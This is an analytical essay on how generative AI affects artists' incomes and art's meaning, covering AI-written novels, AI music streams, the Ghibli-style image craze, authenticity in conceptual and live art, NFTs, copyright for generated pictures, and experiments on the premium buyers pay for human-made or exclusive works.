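Self-published novels are a useful comparison because authors can set their own prices. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 14,419 works of genre fiction published between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched them with daily Amazon sales. The software flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in 20% of the books. These books made 12.1% of the sales, counting only pre-orders and the first 90 days after each book's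 release. Their share of all quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the spring of 2026.

The number of titles selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Both would have grown quickly anyway, because the sample contains no books from before 2023 and so starts with very few titles. Comparing books' earnings over the same launch period is more informative. By that measure, books from 2025 with no detected AI text earned less than those from 2023 in seven of the eight genres. In fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and was least common, they earned 35% more.

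Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that readers' money is spread over more books. They acknowledge that they have found an association, and that genres differ in other ways. Their figures also suggest that authors lost income because each book sold fewer copies, not because prices fell. Total copies sold grew 7.3-fold, less than revenue did, so the average price of a copy rose by about 22%.

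AI has greatly increased the amount of new music but has had much less effect on what people hear. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the streaming service was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by June 2026, more than half of all uploads at the peak, but that these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) classes 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 as fraudulent. If that share still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up less than 0.5% of all streams.

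Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so we can't conclude that listeners reject AI music. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks by October 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, but Deezer's own data show that 57% of people have some, so many have it without knowing. The stock library, by contrast, lets generated pictures compete in its search results, and they took sales from human sellers there. A platform's rules may therefore matter as much to artists' incomes as the quality of the models.

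### Lost sales without lower prices

Step 2 of the argument depends on buyers who don't care whether a person made the picture. The stock library provides strong evidence that many such buyers exist. Its customers could see which images were AI-generated and could filter them out. They still bought generated images, and bought fewer pictures made without AI, even though both kinds cost the same.

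The evidence that prices fall towards the cost of generation is much weaker. Prices at the library couldn't fall, and the average price of the novels rose. The clearest reports of falling prices come from freelancers, such as the Bangladeshi designers who now see logos selling for a dollar or two. For many sellers, the first sign of competition from AI has been fewer buyers.

Goldberg and Lam argue that a stock library's main attractions are reputable sources and secure copyright, which a company can't be sure of getting when it generates an image itself. A library can keep charging for these even when the pictures cost almost nothing to make. The money can go to whoever supplied the pictures, with or without AI, so human sellers can lose much of their income while the price of a stock picture stays the same.

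## Do pictures mean less to viewers when anyone can make them?

A picture's meaning to viewers can also change while its price stays the same. In March 2025, many people thought this was happening to the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind Hayao Miyazaki's films *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Princess Mononoke*. OpenAI had just released a new image model in ChatGPT, and someone pointed out online that it could redraw family photos in the studio's style. Soon people were posting Ghibli versions of their children, their profile pictures and popular memes. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (2025) cites reports that ChatGPT gained more than a million users in one hour during the craze.

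Two days after the release, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel described his own reaction in *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*, an essay in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. A picture of his children reading together delighted him, but by the third picture he felt "a creeping sadness". He fears a "semantic apocalypse", in which art loses its meaning because there are so many imitations. In 30 seconds he generated a version of a crowd scene that had taken a Ghibli artist 15 months. His version lost the chaos of the original because everything moved in one direction, but he thinks enough flawed imitations like this will still make the originals feel less meaningful.

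Viewers might lose interest because they have seen too much of a style, because they can no longer infer from a polished picture that its maker was skilled, or because pictures are all starting to look alike. Taking a break can help someone who is tired of the Ghibli style, but it won't help her tell who drew a picture.

### Getting used to a style

Hoel's explanation starts from semantic satiation, in which a word repeated thirty times starts to sound like noise. One suspected cause is habituation, in which neurons respond more weakly to a repeated stimulus, so the word stops triggering its usual associations. Attention may also shift from the word's meaning to its sound. Hoel thinks a style can lose its meaning for a whole culture in a similar way, even if the repetitions aren't exact.

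A satiated word regains its meaning soon after you stop repeating it, so the analogy supports a lasting loss only if the AI images keep coming. Repetition can also deepen affection. Hoel's children choose *Totoro* every weekend and act out scenes they know by heart. Hoel says the film will now be "just more Ghibli" to him, but he is predicting how he will feel when he watches it the coming weekend. He also mentions people online who say the originals feel less valuable, but people who felt no change had little reason to post about it.

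In the same week, a restored *Princess Mononoke* took an estimated $4 million at 330 IMAX cinemas in its opening weekend, according to Animation Magazine's *GKIDS' 4K Re-Release of 'Princess Mononoke' Rules IMAX Theaters* (2025). Anime Hunch's *Amid the Ghibli OpenAI Controversy* (2025) notes that the film's entire original American run earned less, about $2.4 million. The comparison makes the re-release look more successful than it was, because prices have roughly doubled since 1999 and the original run opened in only eight cinemas. Hazra, of Anime News Network, reported that the second weekend brought in $617,342, a fall of 84%, though devoted fans probably rushed to the first. The imitations clearly didn't keep audiences away in the first few days, and may even have advertised the film, but ticket sales don't measure how much it moved people.

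A better test would show one group hundreds of generated pictures in the style of a film they love, and show another group unrelated pictures. Both groups would then watch the film and rate how much it moved them. If their ratings were similar, or if a difference disappeared within a few weeks, Hoel would have much less reason to worry.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander agrees that people get used to wonders, but argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Colors of Her Coat* that they always have. His main example is ultramarine, a blue pigment that medieval painters got from stone mined in Afghanistan. He found no good figures for the supply, but the AI model Claude roughly estimated 30 kilograms a year for all of medieval Europe. Painters saved it for the Virgin Mary's coat, so a peasant might see a perfect blue only in church. Chemists later learned to make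 ultramarine cheaply, and the artist Yves Klein covered whole canvases with a synthetic version. Alexander admits he would frown at one and walk on. Similarly, hearing the tenor Enrico Caruso required a trip to Italy until records let people hear him twenty times a day at home. By Hoel's reasoning, those listeners would then have found the real Caruso in Naples "just more Caruso".

Alexander leaves open the possibility that something was lost. He considers whether having more music makes up for each piece mattering less, but he wouldn't want more love affairs if each one mattered less. Old arts may make room for new ones when they become easy to produce, as mass-produced images and music made Ghibli's films possible. But he sees no guarantee that this will continue if AI becomes better than every human artist. Each generation may also get its own wonders, such as talking to a machine for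 the first time, but people get bored with those too, as they have with coffee and being safe from cholera.

Alexander's remedy is to relearn attention. Few people are listening to a Mozart symphony at any given moment, although anyone could. The writer G. K. Chesterton claimed that the thousandth sunset could be as beautiful as the first, and Alexander suspects he meant it literally. Alexander suggests that the brain balances what it senses against what it expects, and that people can learn to give more weight to their senses. Small children do this naturally, so they can enjoy the same book over and over. He therefore calls it "a skill issue" if you can't enjoy *Totoro* after seeing too many imitations. He applies this only to individuals. Because some people will lack the skill, he supports Hoel's search for a solution that works for society as a whole.

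Caruso's records, however, gave people more of Caruso, and a listener who pays closer attention to one hears more of what he did. Leitch and Chen (2025) argue in *Unlimited Editions* that older kinds of reproduction kept original and copy distinct, whereas image models blur the line by making new works that appear authentic. They use Kate Compton's phrase "Bach faucet" for an endless supply of work in a style that people used to treasure. In an online discussion of Alexander's essay, also titled *The Colors of Her Coat* (2025), a commenter similarly objected that earlier technologies changed how people connect with an artist, but there was still a human artist to connect with.

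If they are right, attention may not be enough, because the picture must also contain something to find. Hoel sees the threat of death behind the sunny countryside in *Totoro*, though his children can't. When he looked closely at his generated crowd scene, he found it emptier than it first appeared. Someone scrolling past a hundred such pictures can't study them all, and if she learns to ignore them, she will also miss the one that somebody spent a month drawing.

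This answer doesn't cover all of Alexander's examples. Cameras made new pictures rather than copies of paintings, and painters found other things to do. It also matters less for *Totoro*, since viewers know which film they are watching and can decide to give it their full attention. Alexander's advice should therefore work best for art that people already love, and help much less for an unknown illustrator, who needs attention from strangers who don't yet have a reason to give it.

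### When polish stops showing skill

Drawing a polished anime character used to take most people years of practice, so the polish was evidence of the practice. Such evidence is reliable only while people without the skill can't easily fake it. Now that anyone can get the same finish for a few cents, viewers who admired these drawings partly for the skill involved have less reason to be impressed.

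Some buyers have started to demand other evidence. In the Chinese commission community that Shen and colleagues studied, members can challenge an artist they suspect of using AI to an *AI duidu*, a livestreamed drawing bet. The accuser usually sets a subject similar to that of the disputed picture, and often reveals it only after the stream begins. The artist draws on camera, typically for about two hours, while viewers look for signs of tracing and compare her technique with the disputed work. Artists and experienced buyers vote on whether she used AI. When the bet involves money, the stake is commonly two or three times her commission price.

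In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided against the artist. Drawing well on camera shows that an artist could have made the disputed picture, but it doesn't prove that she did. Trying to prove innocence can also backfire. One accuser became more suspicious of an artist whose video started with clean lines and no rough draft. None of the 17 interviewees described a bet that the accused artist won, so the interviews are weak evidence of how often a livestream clears someone.

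Evidence from outside this community, which strongly discourages AI, is limited. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 people, mostly students, and 51.5% agreed that perfect output without a visible process feels less meaningful, a bare majority even though the statement invites agreement. Respondents most often recognised effort from a video of the work being made, and less often from mistakes. Some of the Chinese digital painters in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) had admired the models' progress in 2023 but were uneasy by 2025. One found the pictures "too perfect in a way that feels unsettling". But painters are more likely than most people to look for traces of handwork, and they also have their livelihoods to worry about.

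In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee found that artists on a large art-sharing site won more approval after adopting AI. Viewers marked these artists' pictures as favourites on about 2% of views before adoption and about 3% six months after. If polish no longer impressed anyone, that rate should have fallen. However, the pictures date from the first years of image models, when the finish was still a novelty, and some viewers may not have known how the artists made them. The same result today would be strong evidence that viewers can enjoy polish without taking it as proof of skill. In other studies, people rated a picture lower after learning that a machine made it, which suggests that their enjoyment does depend on believing the picture took skill, though dislike of AI could also explain the lower ratings.

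### Do generated pictures look alike?

Zhou and Lee also measured novelty, using more than 4 million works by over 50,000 people, about 5,800 of whom were known to have adopted AI. For each work, they calculated how much its subject and visual style differed from those of other works. After artists adopted AI, their subjects became less novel on average than those of artists who hadn't, although their most unusual subjects became slightly more unusual. In visual style, both their average and their most unusual pictures became less novel. Zhou and Lee suggest this is partly because people share prompts and customised models that reliably produce a particular look.

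*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), a follow-up study of 31,076 artists, examined who contributed the most unusual subjects. AI users contributed more of them in total, but only because they made more pictures. Had they made the same number as other artists, they would have contributed about 2% fewer. Among AI users, the unusual subjects also came from a wider group of people. The top tenth of contributors' share fell from nearly 35% before image models to about 23% by the end of 2023, while the equivalent share among other artists stayed above 30%. The study covers mostly hobbyists and doesn't measure visual style or whether the unusual ideas were any good.

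Together, the two studies suggest that AI images cover a wider range of subjects in a narrower range of styles. The Ghibli craze was similar, with people posting pictures of different families in the same style.

Image-generating models drift towards clichés when no person guides them. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports an experiment in which one program drew a picture from a sentence, another described the picture, and the first drew again from that description, for a hundred rounds. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. The final pictures of 700 chains fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palace interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". The exact number means little, since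 sorting the chains in batches of a hundred mostly gave 15 to 20 groups per batch. The models were also old, and nobody stepped in when the pictures strayed from the original sentence, as a person who wanted a picture of a prime minister would have.

Human guidance seems to help image models make pictures that people find creative. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), 255 people rated pictures for creativity, and generated pictures scored almost as high as drawings by non-artists when people had given the model more guidance. *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026) found that when Google's Gemini, a newer model, imitated contemporary art, its pictures stayed close to the originals in colour and texture but varied widely in composition.

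The evidence of sameness is clearer in writing. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that the average similarity between petitions rose by 23% after a petition site gave its users an AI writing tool. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that writers who used story ideas from a language model produced stories that readers enjoyed more but that were more alike. Something similar could happen with pictures, since each person who chooses a popular style may be happy with the result while making pictures as a whole more alike.

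*Dream machine* (2026) warns that pictures will become more alike as companies train new models on generated ones, because rare and odd features gradually drop out. How far this goes depends on how much human-made work stays in the training data. If the pictures on a large art site in 2026 were as varied in style as those from 2021, that would be evidence against this worry.

### What people gain by making pictures

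Image generators also let people who can't draw make pictures that matter to them. Hoel's delight at the picture of his children was as real as the sadness that followed. Effort seems to add to this kind of value. *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, by Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, reports an experiment with 174 people in Germany, in which participants valued images more when people had put more effort into creating them with AI. So a picture that someone spent an evening revising may mean more to her than one she got from a one-click filter.

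A Ghibli-style portrait can be precious to the family in it even if it bores strangers who have already seen many like it. The craze for these portraits may have made pictures more meaningful to the people making them and less meaningful to the people scrolling past them.

### Would habituation spare unreproducible works?

A machine can't reproduce an object's history, but the object can still look familiar. Alexander's own example is Jerusalem, which nobody can duplicate. Medieval pilgrims went into raptures there, but Alexander left after three days to look at the architecture in Tel Aviv.

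Readers who replied to him on Astral Codex Ten had mixed experiences with originals. One thought Caravaggio's *Medusa* was only okay in books but got goosebumps in front of it in Florence. Another said no photograph captures the layers of translucent paint in Mark Rothko's canvases. But a third said the *Mona Lisa* can disappoint people who know it from prints, because it is small and has 500 tourists in front of it. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that familiarity with copies does less harm when the original has something visible that the copies lack.

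If habituation spreads by resemblance, it should also affect some artists more than others. Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), in *The Art That Poses Back*, asked twelve artists each to grade ChatGPT's imitations of three of their own works. The imitations matched the originals' colours and textures much better than their composition or ideas. Habituation may therefore affect a painter known for her palette more than one known for her composition, and a conceptual artist less than either.

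Boredom with generated pictures could help handmade ones. A reader of Hoel's essay compared generated pictures to fast food, which spread across Europe until people who had grown up with it began to seek out traditional cooking. Boredom would support the argument's strong conclusion only if viewers tired of generated pictures in particular, rather than of all pictures.

Even if viewers tire of pictures, art prices may not fall. Someone who buys a Monet pays partly because Monet painted it, and that stays true even if pictures of water lilies no longer move her.

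## Which works can an image model not produce?

An unreproducible work can depend on an object's history, a live event, an act by a particular author, or a relationship between the artist and the buyer. For example, someone might sit for a portrait because she wants a certain painter to spend a week looking at her.

Step 3 of the argument, that there are works no image model can generate, is true in all four cases. It's less clear how much this protects artists, because some of these works are very easy to copy, and machines can also make unique objects and put on live shows.

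### Objects with a history

The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained why a perfect copy of a painting is still a fake. He called a work autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* gives the example of the *Madonna del Granduca*, which can only be the one that Raphael painted in 1505. An autographic work can still exist in many copies. Every print from the plate that Rembrandt used for a self-portrait in 1638 is an original, but a print from a replica of the plate isn't. Music and theatre are allographic. Any performance that follows the score or script is genuine, so an orchestra that plays from a score printed last year is still playing Beethoven's Fifth.

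Unlike a painting, a generated picture that exists only as a file has no original worth looking for, since every copy of the file is as good as the first. In *Artificial Authenticity*, the law professor Amy Adler (2023) describes how the Van Gogh Museum sells limited-edition 3D copies of paintings. The copies are so convincing that the museum puts an unbreakable seal on each one to prevent anyone from passing it off as the original.

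Another philosopher, Gregory Currie, imagined a "superxerox" that could duplicate a painting molecule by molecule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Goodman could accept the duplicates as genuine without giving up his distinction. Paintings would become like etchings, with many originals from one source. If buyers also accepted the duplicates as genuine, a Monet would stop being scarce. The museum's seals suggest they wouldn't, at least for now.

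Custom therefore matters as well as history. In 2011 the Whitney Museum in New York wanted to show a neon sign by Glenn Ligon that spells "America", but the sign belonged to Tate Modern in London and ran on British voltage. With Ligon's agreement, the Whitney had the sign's original maker, a Brooklyn company, make another. According to Adler, the museum displayed the new sign under the old one's title and date, as a loan from the Tate, with the words "exhibition copy" in the wall text. The Tate took its own sign down until the show closed. Adler says that if a visitor had ordered the same sign from the same company, it would have been worth no more than an ordinary neon sign.

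She also describes the Shinto shrine at Ise in Japan, which builders have taken apart and rebuilt in new wood about every twenty years, 62 times since 690. Its keepers see rebuilding as the way to preserve the real shrine, while a European conservator would try to save the old timber. People can change their minds about how much an object's history matters.

### Live events

No video generator can let someone attend a dance performance that has already taken place. But the dancer can perform the piece again, and other dancers can learn the steps. Live performances are scarce mainly because the room has a limited number of seats and the dancer has a limited number of evenings.

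The artist Tino Sehgal sells live events to collectors as if they were sculptures. In *Kiss*, a man and a woman on a gallery floor re-enact embraces from famous works of art. Sehgal dislikes the word "performance" and calls his works "constructed situations". *How Does a Museum Buy an Artwork That Doesn’t Physically Exist?* (Lescaze, 2018) describes how the Hirshhorn Museum in Washington bought one. The museum's director, curators and lawyer met Sehgal and his gallery in Manhattan to discuss the terms. Sehgal then recited the contract, and the two sides shook hands. Nobody wrote anything down. Three museum employees are responsible for remembering the work, and if the museum ever resells it, it must use the same oral contract.

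Buyers generally pay five-figure sums for the right to stage one of Sehgal's works. He told Buck (2006), in *Without a trace*, that he sells each work in an edition of four and that it is "a conventional product to a degree". The Stedelijk Museum's *This agreement* treats the contract as his main innovation because it lets museums buy a performance itself, not just the related scores or photographs.

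The contract doesn't make the work hard to imitate. Anyone who has watched *Kiss* could teach it to two friends. Sehgal forbids photographs, but *Enduring Liveness*, an "imaginary retrospective" of his work, credits image searches on Google, Flickr and Instagram. A museum pays for Sehgal's permission and training so that its staging counts as his work.

### Acts by a particular author

Conceptual art is often the easiest art to copy. In 1967 the American artist Sol LeWitt wrote that in conceptual art "the idea becomes the machine that makes the art". The following year he began making wall drawings, and other people now draw most of them from his instructions. The rule for *Wall Drawing 11* is to divide a wall into quarters and fill each quarter with three of four kinds of straight line. Magnus (2018), in *That Some of Sol Lewitt's Later Wall Drawings Aren't Wall Drawings*, calls such a work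 "an algorithm for generating a mural". When an exhibition ends, the museum can paint over the drawing without destroying the work, because somebody can draw it again elsewhere.

LeWitt compared the wall drawings to musical scores, which suggests that they are allographic. But he also decided that each wall drawing must have a single owner, while nobody owns Beethoven's Fifth. *Like a musical score* (Roberts, 2012) quotes a 1970s memo by a Los Angeles curator who had received requests to lend the same wall drawing to museums in New York and Santa Barbara at the same time. After consulting LeWitt, the museum agreed to lend it to both while keeping it on view in Los Angeles.

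A work that can exist in several places at once is scarce only because of its paperwork. In 2012 a collector sued a gallery for allegedly losing the certificate to his LeWitt, which he said he needed to sell the work. Adler describes a similar dispute over a work by Dan Flavin, who made sculptures from ordinary fluorescent tubes. Its owner, the lawyer Stephen Susman, still had the three tubes but had lost the certificate, so Christie's refused to sell it. The Flavin estate refused to write a new certificate, and Susman sued. The two sides settled privately. Adler is fairly sure that the same work now belongs to the Yale University Art Gallery, which lists it as a Flavin. If she is right, the work became unsaleable as a Flavin and was later accepted as one again, for reasons unrelated to the tubes.

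The best-known recent case is Maurizio Cattelan's *Comedian*, a banana duct-taped to a wall. Michigan Public's *A duct-taped banana sells for $6.2 million at an art auction* (2024) reports that three editions sold for $120,000 to $150,000 in 2019. In November 2024 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun bought one at Sotheby's for $6.24 million including fees, against an estimate of $1 million to $1.5 million (Domus, 2024). He received a certificate that lets him tape up a banana and call it *Comedian*. BNN Bloomberg's *The duct-taped banana sells for $6.2 million at Sotheby’s in New York* (2024) reports that the work comes with a detailed manual, and that Sotheby's included a banana and a roll of tape. Sun later ate the banana but still owns the work.

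An image model can draw a taped banana in seconds, and anyone can make a real one, but neither would be *Comedian* without Cattelan's certificate. A certificate alone, though, is worth very little. If you taped a banana to your wall and wrote a certificate for it, your work would be scarcer than Cattelan's, since only one would exist, but nobody would buy it. Cattelan, by contrast, was already famous, visitors had crowded around his banana at an art fair, and the Guggenheim Museum owns an edition. The price Sun paid is also weak evidence of how much most collectors value such works, because two determined bidders are enough to push a price up, and Sun got worldwide publicity for his money.

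### Relations between artist and buyer

Suppose a woman pays a local painter for a portrait and sits for her on six afternoons. If she only wants a good likeness, she is buying commodity art, and an image model could make one from a photograph on her phone. But she may want a picture that records those afternoons, or she may enjoy having someone study her face and talk to her. A generated portrait would then not give her most of what she is paying for.

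Sehgal's *This You*, the work the Hirshhorn bought, is also about a relation. A singer stands outdoors and serenades visitors one at a time, choosing each song according to how the visitor inspires her. A program could also choose a song using a camera image of the visitor, perhaps a more suitable one, but the visitor would miss the experience of having a human stranger look at her and decide.

Machines can supply some parts of such a relationship. They can ask a buyer what she likes, remember her answers, and revise a picture as often as she wants. The Chinese buyers who commission anime characters partly for the conversation might be satisfied with a chatbot if they only want help developing their ideas, but not if they want to deal with a certain artist. Unlike conceptual art, this kind of work doesn't require fame or certificates, because the local painter's time is limited and her sitter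 saw her paint the portrait. However, the painter can't serve many more people than she does now, so she can earn more only by charging more.

### What machines can make, and what would not count

Neither a machine nor a living painter can make the canvas that Van Gogh painted. This limit protects particular works but doesn't give people a general advantage over machines. A robot that paints with a brush also produces a unique canvas with its own history. That canvas could be autographic by Goodman's definition, since even an exact duplicate wouldn't be the one the robot painted.

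Some buyers already accept machines as the makers of objects. At Art Basel Miami Beach in 2025, the digital artist Beeple (Mike Winkelmann) showed robot dogs that photographed the fair and excreted the results as prints. According to Fulton (2026), in *As Art Basel Opens in Miami, Digital Art Faces a Test*, he sold all the robots on the first day for invited guests, at $100,000 each. Buyers knew they were getting a Beeple, though, so we can't tell from this sale whether they would pay for robot art with no famous person behind it.

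Models can also propose concepts. In 1970 a museum at Oberlin College in Ohio invited about seventy conceptual artists to contribute to an exhibition that existed almost entirely in its catalogue. John Baldessari's proposals included having a hundred people say "umbrella" and musicians dress as birds and play whistles in trees. A language model could write a thousand proposals like these in an afternoon, and some would probably be as funny. If an artist chose one and staged it under her own name, it could become her work, much as a wall drawing made by two students is LeWitt's. If nobody adopted it, it would remain a suggestion, unless the public came to accept models as authors. Models may therefore make ideas for conceptual art even more abundant, but such ideas were never hard for buyers to get.

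In other cases a machine can produce the result, but it wouldn't count as the work. The title of LeWitt's *Wall Drawing #48* specifies that four draftsmen "are employed at $4.00 per hour" for four hours a day over four days to draw random straight lines. A mechanical plotter could draw the lines, but nobody can employ a plotter for wages, so the drawing wouldn't follow the instructions. The rule for *Wall Drawing 11* has no such condition, and a plotter could follow it exactly. LeWitt might still have been disappointed, because he came to value what different people did with his plans. When he asked for a drawing "in two separate rooms" in Halifax, Canada, the two people who made it used rooms in their own apartments, in different parts of town.

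A virtual singer is a harder case because a computer-generated figure on a stage could respond to the crowd and give a different show every time, making each concert a live event that nobody could repeat. That may satisfy someone who came to dance with her friends, but for someone who came to hear a person sing, a concert is a human-intrinsic good, meaning one that stops being the same good if a machine provides it.

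Step 3 is therefore safest for works that already exist and for events that are over. For new works, it depends on whether buyers, artists and museums keep insisting on a human being. A museum could show two robots embracing and call it a new work of art. If visitors liked it as much as *Kiss*, live performance would offer human artists less protection.

### Could generated pictures become scarce?

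If a certificate can make a banana scarce, it might also make a generated picture scarce. Adler argues that art prices depend on a "norm of authenticity", a shared practice of tying a work's value to its artist and separating real works from copies. She calls the norm artificial because its rules differ from one artist to the next and can change suddenly. Photographers have relied on it for decades. A negative can produce any number of prints, so a photographer might promise to make only ten and number them. Somebody with a generated picture could likewise print it once, sign the print and delete the file.

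Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) tested this idea on a large scale. Each is a unique entry in a blockchain, a shared digital record, and usually points to a picture. The buyer owns the token, but anyone can save a perfect copy of the picture for free. Adler compares the token to Flavin's certificate. The most famous NFTs predate the wide use of image models, but their sellers faced the same problem of charging for something anyone could have.

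For about a year, digital art sold as NFTs fetched high prices. Christie's sold Beeple's *Everydays: The First 5000 Days* as an NFT for $69.3 million in March 2021. UBS's *All about NFTs* reports that sales of art-related NFTs grew more than a hundredfold that year, to $2.6 billion. Many of the buyers were traders. The Art Newspaper (2022) reported that resales made up 73% of the market's value in 2021, up from about a quarter the year before.

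The fall was almost as fast. Christie's NFT sales dropped 96% between 2021 and 2022, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie’s Helped Drive the Art World’s NFT Craze*. Fortune (2022) reported that the cheapest picture in the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a series of thousands of cartoon apes, cost 153.7 ether (the cryptocurrency used to buy them) at the end of April 2022 and 72.4 ether four months later. The apes were therefore losing value even relative to a falling cryptocurrency market. By October 2026 their asking price was 97% below its 2022 peak, according to the Hong Kong news site 星島頭條's *方力申自爆買NFT勁蝕 回顧昔日大熱項目 「無聊猿」暴瀉97% 交易平台逐一關閉* (2026).

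The tokens stayed just as scarce while their prices collapsed. Each ape was still one of a kind, but anyone could issue another series of cartoon animals, and many buyers had wanted an ape mainly to resell it at a profit. The crash shows that people can stop wanting a scarce thing, but it doesn't prove that artificial scarcity always fails, because so much of the market was speculation.

Tokens have lasted better where buyers have another reason to want the work. Schneider (2026), in *Nifty Gateway has shut down, but NFTs are not dead*, reports that the artist duo LoVid now uses tokens as certificates of authenticity for paintings, photographs and videos. In December 2025 the Museum of Modern Art in New York accepted eight CryptoPunks, small pixel portraits that helped start the craze. Fulton points out that a museum's endorsement benefits collectors who own the rest of a series. Museums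 may also want CryptoPunks because they were early, and a new series of generated portraits couldn't have that history, however good it looked.

### Copyright in generated pictures

A photographer who sells ten numbered prints can use copyright to stop a poster company from selling thousands more, but in the United States the owner of a purely AI-generated picture can't. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he said his program had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that a work needs a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

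The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court hasn't endorsed it. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up the question in another case. The ruling also doesn't cover most AI pictures, because people usually guide the model and often edit the result. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that the courts didn't decide how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler gave up the argument that he was the author himself. An illustrator who repaints half of a generated picture may have some copyright protection, but someone who types one sentence and accepts the first result should expect none.

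This matters most to people who license pictures. If a magazine runs a purely generated drawing of a house on a pile of coins, a rival can copy it without paying. A seller can make customers promise not to share a file, but the promise doesn't bind a stranger who finds the picture online.

Copyright matters less to people who sell originals. Adler points out that the Guggenheim has no right to stop anyone from taping up a banana. She thinks copies often increase demand for the original, and cites Wade Guyton, who makes paintings with an inkjet printer. Before Christie's auctioned one of them in 2014, he posted a photograph of his printer making more copies of it. The painting still sold for $3.5 million, above the highest estimate. One sale can't show that the copies raised the price, and Guyton already had collectors who wanted his work. An unknown person who prints and signs a generated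 picture has no such collectors and can't use copyright to stop others from selling the same picture for less.

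## Do buyers pay more for a work because a person made it?

Step 4 of the argument is that buyers will keep paying for whatever makes a work impossible for a model to reproduce. Collectors paid for famous names and old canvases long before image models existed, so the harder question is whether buyers will pay more for human making by itself. Suppose a shop sells two unsigned, equally attractive prints of a harbour, one drawn by a person and the other generated by a model. If shoppers will pay £12 for the drawn one and £10 for the generated one, the human-made premium is £2.

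The stock library's customers showed little sign of being willing to pay more for pictures made by people, since they could filter out generated pictures and bought them anyway. But a company that needs a picture for its website has less reason to care who made it than someone choosing a picture for their bedroom.

### Why a human maker might matter

Some people value an object because a particular person handled it. A fan may pay far more for a guitar her favourite musician played than for a new one of the same model. People may also value a work as evidence of a performance, and making a perfect copy of a painting is less of an achievement than making the original. The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested both explanations in 2012, using hypothetical stories about originals and duplicates, and found support for each.

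*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews later research and adds that people credit humans with experiences and intentions that they don't credit to machines. A viewer of a funeral painting may want to know that somebody felt grief. Buyers may also want their money to go to a person.

These motives would help different artists. If buyers want something the artist touched, a painter benefits but an illustrator who sells digital prints doesn't. If they admire skill, the illustrator benefits too, as long as they believe she did the drawing. If they want contact with another mind, even a clumsy sketch might satisfy them.

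Buyers may also want a work because others can't have it. That motive doesn't depend on a person having made the work, because a seller can also limit an AI-generated picture to one print.

### Having what others cannot

Imas and Madarász (2020), in *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion*, propose that owning a thing is more enjoyable when somebody else wants it and has to go without. In a simplified version of their model, the value of an object to its owner is

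v + a(w − v)

Here v is what the object is worth to her for its own sake, w is the most it is worth to anyone who has to go without it, and a measures how much she cares about the difference. The extra term applies only when w is larger than v. If she values a print at £10 for its own sake, the most it is worth to anyone who can't have it is £16, and a is 0.5, then owning the print is worth £13 to her.

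To test this, Imas and Madarász auctioned a T-shirt they had designed for the experiment. In some groups, they announced that they had barred a few randomly chosen people from bidding. People normally bid less when they have fewer rivals. But when they excluded two people from a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than people in groups where all six could bid.

The remaining bidders might just have enjoyed being chosen, so in another version the researchers excluded the people who had said they liked the shirt least, and told the others so. These bidders had also been chosen, but they knew the excluded people didn't much want the shirt. The effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

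A further experiment removed the competition, so that one person's purchase didn't affect anyone else's chances. Randomly excluding other people from buying the T-shirt still raised willingness to pay for it by nearly 50%. Imas's 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* reports that willingness to pay "roughly doubled", which may reflect later data.

The essay also describes newer experiments with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. The researchers varied how much AI involvement the description mentioned and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy raised bids by 44% for human-made prints and by 21% for AI-generated ones.

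If human-made and AI-generated prints both sold for $10 when there were many copies, a human-made print would sell for $14.40 if it were the only copy, and a generated one for $12.10. The human-made print would then cost 19% more. Whatever the starting prices, the ratio of human to AI prices rises by 19% when there is only one copy of each (1.44 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 1.19).

The exclusivity premium was therefore about half as large for AI work. Imas thinks AI involvement makes a picture seem reproducible however many copies the seller says exist. Bidders may have doubted that the seller would stop at one copy, in which case a trustworthy public register of prints could raise the 21% premium. Or they may have thought that anyone could generate something very similar, which a register wouldn't prevent. Imas doesn't give the number of bidders or the margins of error, so the gap between 44% and 21% may be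 less certain than it looks.

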